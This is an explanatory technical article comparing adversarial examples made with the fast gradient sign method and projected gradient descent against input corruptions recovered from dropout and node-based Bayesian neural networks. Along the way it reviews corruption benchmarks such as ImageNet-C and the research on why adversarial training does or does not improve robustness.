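# Adversarial examples and input corruptions derived from Bayesian neural networks: whether they share an objective, and what follows for robustness

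## What are adversarial examples, common corruptions and Bayesian neural networks?

An image classifier can label a clean photograph correctly and fail on a slightly different version of it. An adversarial example is a version that somebody has changed slightly on purpose to make the model get it wrong. A common corruption is ordinary damage, such as sensor noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, that isn't aimed at any particular model. A Bayesian neural network, which has random variables inside it, can also be used to produce altered images. For each random draw, one can search for a change to the input image that has the same effect on the output. Two research groups have noted that this search resembles a well-known way of making adversarial examples. How close the resemblance is matters for robustness, because both adversarial examples and images altered through a Bayesian neural network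 can serve as training data.

### Classifiers and their gradients

A classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

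The loss ℓ(ω, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights ω does on an image x whose true label is y. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

Training relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The images stay fixed, the gradient lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and the optimiser moves the weights the other way. The same backward pass through the network can also produce the gradient with respect to the input. Now the weights stay fixed, and there is one entry per pixel value. For a single linear unit with output w·x, the gradient with respect to the weights is x and the gradient with respect to the input is w. For a full network with cross-entropy loss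 the chain rule gives

∇ₓℓ = Jᵀ(p − e_y)

where J is the input Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels), p is the vector of probabilities, and e_y has a 1 in the place of the true class and 0 elsewhere. If the first class is correct in the example above, p − e_y is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). The label enters only through this vector. J describes how the outputs respond to the pixels, whatever the right answer is.

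### Small changes and ordinary damage

The size of a change δ to an image depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. For δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), the L2 norm is 0.05 and the L∞ norm is 0.04. The two can differ much more when an image has many pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which here run from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, about 0.03, gives an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 1.74. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms. The first change is therefore about 32 times smaller than the second in the L∞ norm, but 1.7 times larger in the L2 norm.

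Attackers usually keep their changes within a small limit on one of these norms. Corruptions have no such limit, and impulse noise can turn a pixel fully black or white. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, assume only that the L2 size of a corruption has a finite bound. This is a very weak assumption, since no change to an image of 3,072 values between 0 and 1 can have an L2 size above about 55.

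Size is not the only difference. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average and adversarial robustness as a minimum:

- corruption robustness: E over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )
- adversarial robustness: minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here f(x) stands for the predicted class and b for the attacker's budget. The first line draws corruptions at the rate at which they occur in the world, without reference to the classifier. The second takes the worst change within the budget, and which change is worst depends on the classifier. (Read literally, the formula picks one δ for all images. Attackers normally pick a new one for each image, which puts the minimum inside the probability.)

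The remedies have differed too. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, looked at the top entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for both problems. Those for adversarial robustness all used images from generative models as extra training data, while those for corruption robustness used only rule-based data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images according to fixed rules.

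### How the corruption benchmarks work

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built the standard test sets. For ImageNet-C they ran 15 corruption algorithms over the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

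Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 images in ten classes. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports 50,000 images per corruption type for ImageNet-C and 10,000 for CIFAR-10-C. Four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are for tuning a method without using the main test corruptions. Some researchers use all 19 types, which is why *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2022) counts 95 corruptions. In every case, the rule is to test on these images and never train on them.

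Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale a model's error rates against those of AlexNet, an early deep network. The corruption error for one type is the model's error rate summed over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 types, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

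ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. The mCE is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, so it is not itself an error rate. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained their own ResNet-50 and measured an average error of 58.1% on the same corruptions. Relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error before comparing them. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on it, which means that corruption raises its error slightly more than AlexNet's, and that its better mCE mostly reflects better accuracy on clean images. mCE values also can't be compared between benchmarks. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, uses the same ratio but with 49 corruption types and its own reference errors.

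### How informative the benchmarks still are

A good score on ImageNet-C is supposed to show that a model is robust to corruptions it wasn't trained on, but this inference can fail in two ways.

A training recipe can resemble the test corruptions without including them. Mintun and colleagues found that networks trained on overlaid, shifted copies of images did well on motion blur, which the overlays look like, although the recipe included no blur. They then trained networks on 512 combinations of basic image alterations and measured the distance between each combination and each CIFAR-10-C corruption in the feature space of a trained network. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, this distance and test error had a rank correlation above 0.6.

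So they built a second test, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C). They wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that a network with default training would have about the same error on both tests. The table gives ResNet-50's average error in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1 | 57.7 |
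| AutoAugment (a learned mix of alterations) | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix (blends several altered copies) | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |

Patch Gaussian gains almost nine points on the original test but only about one on the new one, while AugMix keeps more than half of its gain. Five models whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new test is probably not just harder. Gains from any method that trains on noise-like images may also fail to carry over to new corruptions, because three of the 15 standard corruptions are noise.

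ImageNet-C-bar is still used and still difficult. In *Later Is Better* (2026), small vision transformers that process fewer image patches to save computation correctly classified about half of its images at the highest severity.

The other failure concerns training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on web images, since the web is full of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. They found such pictures in LAION-400M, a large web collection, by searching for the names of the corruptions. In a statistical comparison of image features, the distance from LAION to ImageNet-C was about 40, while the distance to their own replacement test was about 70.

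That test, LAION-C, has six artificial distortions, including mosaics of other photographs, bent vertical lines and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Models and human observers sort each image into one of only 16 broad classes. The best model, from the EVA family, reached 67.5% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the best human observer, 54.1% for GPT-4o (a 2024 model) and 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet.

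However, a model's difficulty with a distortion is only weak evidence that the distortion is new to it. At full strength, the sticker distortion covers about 92% of the object, which would be hard to recognize even if the model were familiar with the distortion. A fine-tuning experiment provides better evidence. Training one large model on the distortions raised its score on vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%, so the images contained the information it needed, and it had lacked practice with them.

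Recent ImageNet-C scores are consistent with this. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists an mCE of 76.7 for the standard ResNet-50, 66.5 for ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe, and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on unlabeled images. Its table does not specify whether that is an mCE or a plain error rate, but it is far below ResNet-50's score on either measure. On CIFAR-10-C, which uses small images, Siedel and colleagues reach 93.54% accuracy.

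A high ImageNet-C score is therefore weak evidence that a web-scale model can handle unfamiliar damage. This objection applies much less to networks trained only on clean CIFAR-10 or ImageNet pictures, which most experiments with Bayesian and dropout networks use. For these networks, the concern raised by ImageNet-C-bar is more serious.

### Bayesian neural networks and dropout

Ordinary training ends with a single value for every weight. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over some of its parameters instead. It starts from a prior p(θ), which expresses what parameter values are plausible before any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data D to give the posterior,

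p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

which puts more weight on settings that explain the data well. To make a prediction, one draws several settings from the posterior, runs the network with each, and averages the results.

The trouble is p(D), an integral over every possible setting, which is out of reach for a network with millions of weights. Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution q, often a Gaussian, and adjusts q to maximise

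E_q[ log p(D | θ) ] − KL( q ‖ p )

The first term measures how well the network fits the data, averaged over random draws from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior and is zero when they are the same. The two terms conflict. For example, if a noise variable has a Gaussian prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, shrinking its standard deviation to 0.1 makes the network's output steadier, which usually improves the fit. But it also raises the second term by 0.65, so the noise shrinks this much only if the first term improves by more than 0.65.

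Trinh and colleagues (2022) use a node-based Bayesian network, in which each weight has a single value and random variables multiply the signals going into and out of each layer's units. Since a network has far fewer units than weights, q is much smaller and takes less computation to learn. One random draw Z of the multipliers gives a stochastic output f_Z(x), and the average over draws is the mean output f̂(x).

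A dropout network is the simplest of this type. During training, it multiplies each hidden unit by 0 with some probability, say one half, and by 1 otherwise. At test time, it keeps every unit and multiplies its activation by the probability that the unit was kept in training. A unit with activation 2 contributes 0 or 2 in training, 1 on average, and 2 × 0.5 = 1 at test time. In a network with several layers, this scaling only approximates the true average. Unlike in the usual form of variational inference, the user sets the noise level by hand.

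### Where the comparison comes from

The fast gradient sign method of Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy makes adversarial examples by moving every pixel a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. In *Dropout as Data Augmentation* (2015), Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues wanted to know what dropout noise would look like as a change to the image. They searched by gradient descent for an input whose activations in the noise-free network match those of the dropout network on the original image, and introduced the search with the words "Similarly to adversarial examples from Goodfellow". In 2022, Trinh and colleagues did much the same for node-based networks, with a penalty on the size of the change. They called the result an implicit corruption and described their procedure as "similar to the method of finding adversarial examples" of Goodfellow and colleagues.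 Both groups make the comparison in a single sentence and claim only that the procedures are similar.

A stronger claim is that the methods share an objective, which could mean that they solve the same optimisation problem when they produce an altered image. Checking this requires comparing their formulas to see what each search minimises or maximises, which set of inputs it covers, and whether it uses the true label.

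Sharing an objective could also mean that training on the altered images minimises the same loss as a function of the weights. The answer in this sense need not follow from the answer in the first, because two procedures may produce different individual images and still penalise the same property of the network, such as a large input Jacobian, over a whole training run.

Sharing an objective could instead mean only that both kinds of training yield the same robustness. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and accuracy under attack can test this directly, but similar scores would not establish a shared loss, because quite different training methods can produce them.

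## How does the fast gradient sign method make an adversarial example?

The fast gradient sign method approximates the change to an image that most increases a network's loss when no pixel may change by more than ε. Finding that change exactly is intractable in general for a deep network, and the first adversarial examples came from a slow numerical search run separately for each image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaces the loss with its linear approximation, for which a one-line formula gives the best change.

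### The best step for a linearised loss

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓℓ(ω, x, y). For a small change η to the image,

ℓ(ω, x + η, y) ≈ ℓ(ω, x, y) + g·η

The dot product g·η is a sum with one term gᵢηᵢ per pixel value. Since the L∞ limit applies to each value separately, each term can be made as large as possible without regard to the others. The best ηᵢ is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, so

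η = ε sign(∇ₓℓ(ω, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each input value by ε, in the direction given by the sign of g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Goodfellow and colleagues write the loss as J(θ, x, y). The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. With g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and ε = 0.1, the step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted rise is 0.071. The third value moves as far as the first, although it contributes only 0.001 to the rise. Under an L2 limit, the best step would be proportional to g, so the third value would hardly move.

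The attacker computes g with one backward pass, adds ε·sign(g) to the image, and clips any pixel values outside the valid range. The attacker needs the true label because g equals Jᵀ(p − e_y), so a different label would usually change some of the signs.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues also used this calculation to explain why adversarial examples exist. For a single linear unit with n inputs and weights w, changing the input by η = ε sign(w) raises the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This equals εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. Each input changes by at most ε, but the change in output grows with n. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.25, the output rises by 1.96 for an image of 784 pixels and by 7.68 for one with 3,072 values.

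Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier speculation had attributed them to extreme non-linearity. Designers choose units that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. An attack derived from a linear model, which needs little computation, should therefore also work on these networks.

They also tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They made adversarial examples on a maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions, and ran two simpler classifiers on them. When a softmax classifier with no hidden layer and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. This fits the idea that the maxout network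 had learned something close to a linear classifier, though that idea doesn't account for all of the shared errors.

### Logistic regression, where the method is exact

For logistic regression, FGSM involves no approximation. The label y is −1 or 1, and the model assigns class 1 the probability σ(w·x + b), where σ is the logistic function. The loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). The image x affects this loss only through the margin y(w·x + b), and the loss always rises as the margin falls.

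The FGSM step is −εy sign(w). It lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and no other change within the limit can lower it further. Training on these worst-case images therefore minimises the average of

ζ( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b) )

(The published formula also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only when y = 1.)

The result looks like L1 weight decay, a standard penalty that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But the attack's penalty is inside ζ, so it adds little to the loss when the model classifies an image with a large margin. If ε‖w‖₁ is 1, the attack adds 0.38 to the loss at a margin of 1 and less than 0.0001 at a margin of 10, while weight decay adds the same amount at both margins. Goodfellow and colleagues found that even a weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer of a maxout network was too large, leaving the error on the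 training set above 5%, whereas adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

### The experiments of 2014

Most of the experiments used MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. On all ten digits, the same ε produced error rates of 99.9% in a softmax classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, whose wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%.

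An ε of 0.25 is a visible change. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by pointing out that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits. On photographs, they changed the output of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with an ε of only 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Averaging over models barely helped. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random seeds, had 91.1% error when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted one member.

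Training on the adversarial examples helped much more. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised

½ ℓ(ω, x, y) + ½ ℓ(ω, x + ε sign(∇ₓℓ(ω, x, y)), y)

so that half of the loss came from clean images and half from adversarial ones. Every training step made new adversarial examples against the current weights. The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists. The optimiser therefore can't anticipate how the attack will change when the weights do.

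Adversarial training cut a maxout network's error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes per 10,000 images. The network already used dropout. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had 1.14% clean error without adversarial training and averaged 0.78% over five runs with it. With adversarial training, the larger network's error on FGSM examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for a maxout network without it.

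They also tried perturbing the hidden layers. In networks whose hidden activations have no upper limit, training made the activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. Perturbing the input usually worked better.

### Random noise of the same size

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether adversarial training worked merely because it exposed the network to altered images. They trained maxout networks on two kinds of random noise. The first randomly added +ε or −ε to each pixel, so it changed each image by as much as FGSM does and differed only in the pattern of signs. The second changed each pixel by an amount drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε.

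| Training images for the maxout network | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random ±ε noise | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Half clean, half FGSM (larger network) | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training on inputs with random noise added left the networks about as vulnerable to adversarial examples as before. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" explains that noise with zero mean, drawn independently for each pixel, has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, including the gradient. Many draws therefore barely change the loss, and many lower it.

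In the linear unit above, with 784 weights all of size 0.01, an FGSM step of 0.25 moves the output by 1.96. Random ±0.25 noise moves it by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The FGSM shift is 28 times that standard deviation, and this ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so random draws almost never come close to the worst case in a large image.

Goodfellow and colleagues connected adversarial training to noise in two ways. They interpreted it as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss under uniform noise between −ε and ε, since the largest loss in a set is never below the average. This bound is guaranteed only if the FGSM step finds the largest loss, as it does in logistic regression. They also interpreted it as a search for hard examples, in which the many harmless noisy versions of an image are skipped and the network trains only on one it is likely to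 get wrong.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also distinguishes training on adversarial examples from ordinary data augmentation. People usually augment a training set with changes they expect to meet in use, such as shifted images. Adversarial examples are "unlikely to occur naturally" and are meant to expose flaws in the classifier. The 2014 argument therefore doesn't imply that training on them should help with blur or fog.

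### Evidence against the linear explanation

FGSM has held up better than the explanation published with it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the unit's ordinary output w·x grows in proportion to n, just as εmn does, if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. The perturbation therefore doesn't grow relative to the output. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. The L2 change needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the images rose from 4.6 to 31. Spread over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

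Tanay and Griffin's other counterexample was a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to use only the right half. Changing an image along the classifier's gradient turned that half grey and then the opposite colour, which is a real change of class. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that they arise when the boundary between classes lies very close to the data, tilted along directions in which the training images hardly vary.

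Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are linear between an image and its adversarial version. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they follow one linear formula in each small region of input space and switch formulas at the borders. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every border that a given line crosses. Lines in the FGSM direction crossed many borders, generally more than lines in random directions did. On one of the two datasets they used, the median ratio of FGSM crossings to random crossings was 1.36 for normally trained networks, although for a quarter of the lines it was 0.99 or less.

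Many borders don't necessarily mean much bending, since neighbouring formulas can be almost the same. So they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. This is strong evidence that the loss is not close to linear over the whole step. FGSM can still work, because the step raises the loss as long as the gradients along the way mostly agree with its direction, even if their sizes vary a lot.

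Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but that which directions are sensitive depends on how a network packs more features than it has neurons into the same space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list local linearity as one proposal among several and call the origins of adversarial examples mysterious. They estimate that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class extend in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of that class. Almost any image would then lie close to images the network assigns to every other class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes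 were more robust, a correlation that fits their account but doesn't establish the cause.

### Repeated steps and the failure of one-step training

If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker can do better by recomputing it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from the image, or from a random point within the limit, and repeats

δ ← clip( δ + α sign(∇ₓℓ(ω, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

with a step size α that is usually smaller than ε. The clipping returns any pixel that has moved too far to the edge of the allowed range. A single step with α = ε, starting from the image itself, is FGSM.

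Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described FGSM and PGD as ways to approximate the worst-case loss, and adversarial training as adjusting the weights to minimise that loss. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD with ε = 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten points.

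Training on FGSM examples can leave a network with no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255 and measured 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. They named the failure catastrophic overfitting, because robustness to PGD disappears suddenly during training. In a similar run, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, saw accuracy under PGD fall from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the training data, so the linear approximation that FGSM relies on was no longer useful.

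*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) had already explained how this can happen. A network can reach an equally low training loss on FGSM examples by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface that bends sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there points in a direction useless for an attack.

One sign of the second outcome is that examples made on another network do more damage than examples made on the network itself. Tramèr and colleagues noted a hint of this in the 2014 results. Adversarial examples made on the original maxout network caused 19.6% error in the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by examples made on the trained network itself. Both figures are far below 89.4%, so the training did protect against one-step attacks, but neither figure measures protection against PGD.

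Starting FGSM from a random point within the limit raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01% in Wong and colleagues' experiment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this remedy fails at ε = 10/255. They attributed most of its benefit to smaller perturbations, since shortening the FGSM step to 7/255 worked about as well. Their remedy penalizes differences between gradients at nearby points.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared the weights after a collapse with a running average of the weights from earlier in training. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness to PGD, so minimising the loss would do little to reverse the collapse. Resetting the weights to the average prevented the collapse when Pan combined it with a modified training loss, but not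 in plain FGSM training.

If ε is small enough, the loss stays close to linear within the limit and the problem mostly disappears. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) relied on this by using one-step training for most of its corruption experiments and switching to ten-step PGD only when ε was 8/255 or above.

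## How is an input corruption recovered from a stochastic network?

The fast gradient sign method computes a change to the image from the gradient of the loss. Bouthillier and colleagues instead started from dropout noise inside the network and searched for a change to the image that would reproduce it. If such a change exists for every random draw of the noise, training on the changed images without dropout would be much the same as training with dropout. Dropout would then be a kind of data augmentation that requires no domain knowledge.

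### Matching the activations of one layer

Take a network with one hidden layer. It computes h(x) = xW + b and then rect(h), which replaces negative values with zero. Dropout draws a random mask m of zeros and ones and multiplies the activations by it, entry by entry (⊙). To recover an input, one records the masked activations for an image x, removes the mask, and adjusts a new input x* by gradient descent to minimise

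L(x, x*) = ‖ rect(h(x*)) − m ⊙ rect(h(x)) ‖²

The weights stay fixed throughout. In one version of the paper, Bouthillier and colleagues compare this search with the slower numerical search of Szegedy and colleagues rather than with the fast gradient sign method that followed it.

The search can be illustrated with a layer whose two units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The input (0.8, 0.3) produces activations of 1.1 and 0.5. If the mask drops the second unit, the target is (1.1, 0), and gradient descent from the original input approaches (0.55, 0.55), which matches the target exactly. Dropping the unit therefore has the same effect on this layer's output as lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by 0.25 each. But (0.3, 0.8) also matches, because the second unit outputs zero when x₁ − x₂ is negative. So the solution isn't unique even for this small layer, and which one the search finds depends on the starting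 point.

In a realistic layer, there may be no input that matches the target exactly, because the target fixes the value of every unit that stays on and requires all the others to be zero. Bouthillier and colleagues used 2,500 units in the first layer, but an MNIST image has only 784 pixels to adjust. They therefore assume only that some input x* matches the target approximately.

### Why one input rarely fits every layer

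Deeper networks add another difficulty because dropout draws a new mask at each layer. Suppose x* exactly reproduces the noisy activations of the first layer. Both networks then compute the same second-layer activations, but the dropout network applies a second mask that sets a random subset of them to zero. The two networks still agree at the second layer only if this mask drops no active units.

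If each of d units survives with probability p and a fraction s of them are active, the chance of this is p^(ds). For 1,000 units, of which 15% are active and half survive, it is 0.5¹⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. (The paper gives 10⁻⁴⁷.)

This rules out an exact match at both layers, but a compromise may still come fairly close at each, and how close has to be measured. To avoid the compromise, Bouthillier and colleagues propose recovering a separate input for every hidden layer, so a network with n hidden layers would train on n + 1 versions of each image.

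Even good matches wouldn't make the training identical to dropout. The update to a layer's weights depends on the activations from the layer below. Under dropout these are the masked activations, while a recovered input produces noise-free activations that only resemble them. Another difference comes from a well-known explanation of dropout, which is that the random removal itself helps by preventing units from relying on particular other units. If so, a network trained on recovered inputs loses that benefit.

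### Training on the recovered inputs

Bouthillier and colleagues tested this with fully connected networks that had hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,250 units. The reference networks dropped 20% of the inputs and 50% of the hidden units. For the comparison, they computed one x* for every training image at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data). They used the current weights and 20 steps of gradient descent. They then trained the network on the original images for one epoch and on the recovered images for the next. With only two hidden layers, a single x* per image was a good enough compromise.

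| Training | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout on the input only | 1.12% | 40.9% |
| Dropout on the input and hidden layers | 0.95% | 39.0% |
| Original and recovered inputs | 0.99% | 37.9% |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so the network trained on recovered inputs made four more mistakes than the dropout network on MNIST and 110 fewer on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't report how much these figures vary between runs. The difference of four mistakes is surely noise, and the CIFAR-10 difference might be too. Bouthillier and colleagues concluded that recovered inputs can replace dropout, and that preventing units from relying on each other may matter less than people had thought.

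The recovered inputs probably replaced only the hidden-layer noise. In notes on the first version of the paper, the machine learning researcher Hugo Larochelle pointed out that the supposedly noise-free network still used dropout on its input, which makes the top row of the table the right baseline. The recovered inputs still improve on that baseline by 0.13 points on MNIST and 3.0 points on CIFAR-10. Larochelle also suggested giving them to a different type of classifier, such as a support vector machine. If they helped there too, they would reflect something about the data and not just the network that produced them.

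If dropout works by generating varied inputs, as the augmentation view holds, then varying the dropout rate should add variety and improve results. Bouthillier and colleagues tested this by drawing a new rate between 0 and 0.5 for each training example and layer. In networks with a saturating activation function, the error fell from 1.02% to 0.91% on MNIST and from 39.61% to 38.42% on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the prediction, but variety wasn't the only difference, because the change also cut the average rate in the hidden layers from 0.5 to 0.25.

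These experiments don't test robustness, because all the test images were clean. The CIFAR-10 networks were weak, with errors near 40%, because they treated each image as an unordered list of pixel values. Bouthillier and colleagues left open whether the method scales to large networks.

### Where the recovered inputs lie

Data augmentation works only if an altered image keeps its label. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, ran the same kind of search on artificial data simple enough to plot. In one experiment, the inputs were single numbers from two overlapping classes, and the network had one hidden layer of 128 units with multiplicative Gaussian noise. For each input, they drew the noise 10,000 times and recovered an input for each draw. The recovered inputs spread widely around points well inside a class and much less around points near the class boundary.

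The input change that matches a given shift in a hidden activation is smallest near the decision boundary, because training makes the activations change fastest there. If a noise draw shifts an activation by 0.1 and the activation changes by 0.5 per unit of input, the matching input change is 0.2. If the activation changes by 2 per unit of input, the matching input change is 0.05.

With two-dimensional inputs, the spread also depended on direction. Near the boundary, the clouds of recovered inputs were long parallel to it and narrow across it, so most recovered inputs stayed on the correct side. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal argue that noise in the hidden layers may therefore be better than fixed-size noise added to the input, which could be too weak inside a class and too strong near its edge. They recovered inputs only for these toy problems, where it is easy to see which side of the boundary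 a point is on. Still, the result suggests that a trained network will tend to classify its own recovered inputs correctly, because training has shaped the region they fall in.

### From dropout to node-based networks

Trinh and colleagues took up the idea in 2022, with learned noise in place of dropout masks and robustness to corruptions as the goal. In their node-based Bayesian network, layer ℓ computes

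hˡ = ( Wˡ( fˡ⁻¹ ⊙ zˡ ) + bˡ ) ⊙ sˡ

fˡ = σ(hˡ)

where fˡ⁻¹ is the output of the layer below, Wˡ and bˡ are the weights and biases, and σ is the activation function. The random vector zˡ multiplies the signals coming into the layer, and sˡ multiplies each unit's result before the activation function. Together, the multipliers of all the layers form one draw Z.

Suppose a unit receives the signals (2, 1), with weights (0.5, −0.3) and a bias of 0.1. Without noise it computes 0.8. With the multipliers z = (1.2, 0.9) and s = 1.1, it computes 1.13. The prior over the multipliers is a Gaussian centred on 1, and training fits the approximate posterior q(Z) as a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians.

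Noise on the input to the first layer already is an input corruption, since multiplying a pixel of 0.5 by 1.2 is the same as adding 0.1 to it. The correspondence also runs in the other direction for a single neuron. In their 2024 paper, Trinh and colleagues write

w·(x + ε) = (w ⊙ ξ)·x, with ξ = 1 + ε/x

so that adding ε to the input has the same effect as multiplying each weight by the matching entry of ξ. The division fails for a pixel that is exactly zero, and the required multipliers depend on the image.

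For random multipliers spread over many layers, no such formula is available. Trinh and colleagues could have put noise only in the first layer. They put it in every layer because activation functions such as the rectifier can weaken a disturbance on its way through the network, and because more random variables can stand for more varied corruptions. The price is that the link to the input becomes an assumption: for a draw Z, there is some corruption g(x) such that

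f_Z(x) = f̂(x + g(x))

Here f_Z(x) is again the stochastic output and f̂ the mean output.

### The implicit corruption loss

To find the corruption, Trinh and colleagues keep the network and the draw fixed and use gradient descent to look for an image xᶜ that minimises

½ ‖ f_Z(x) − f̂(xᶜ) ‖² + (λ/2) ‖ xᶜ − x ‖²

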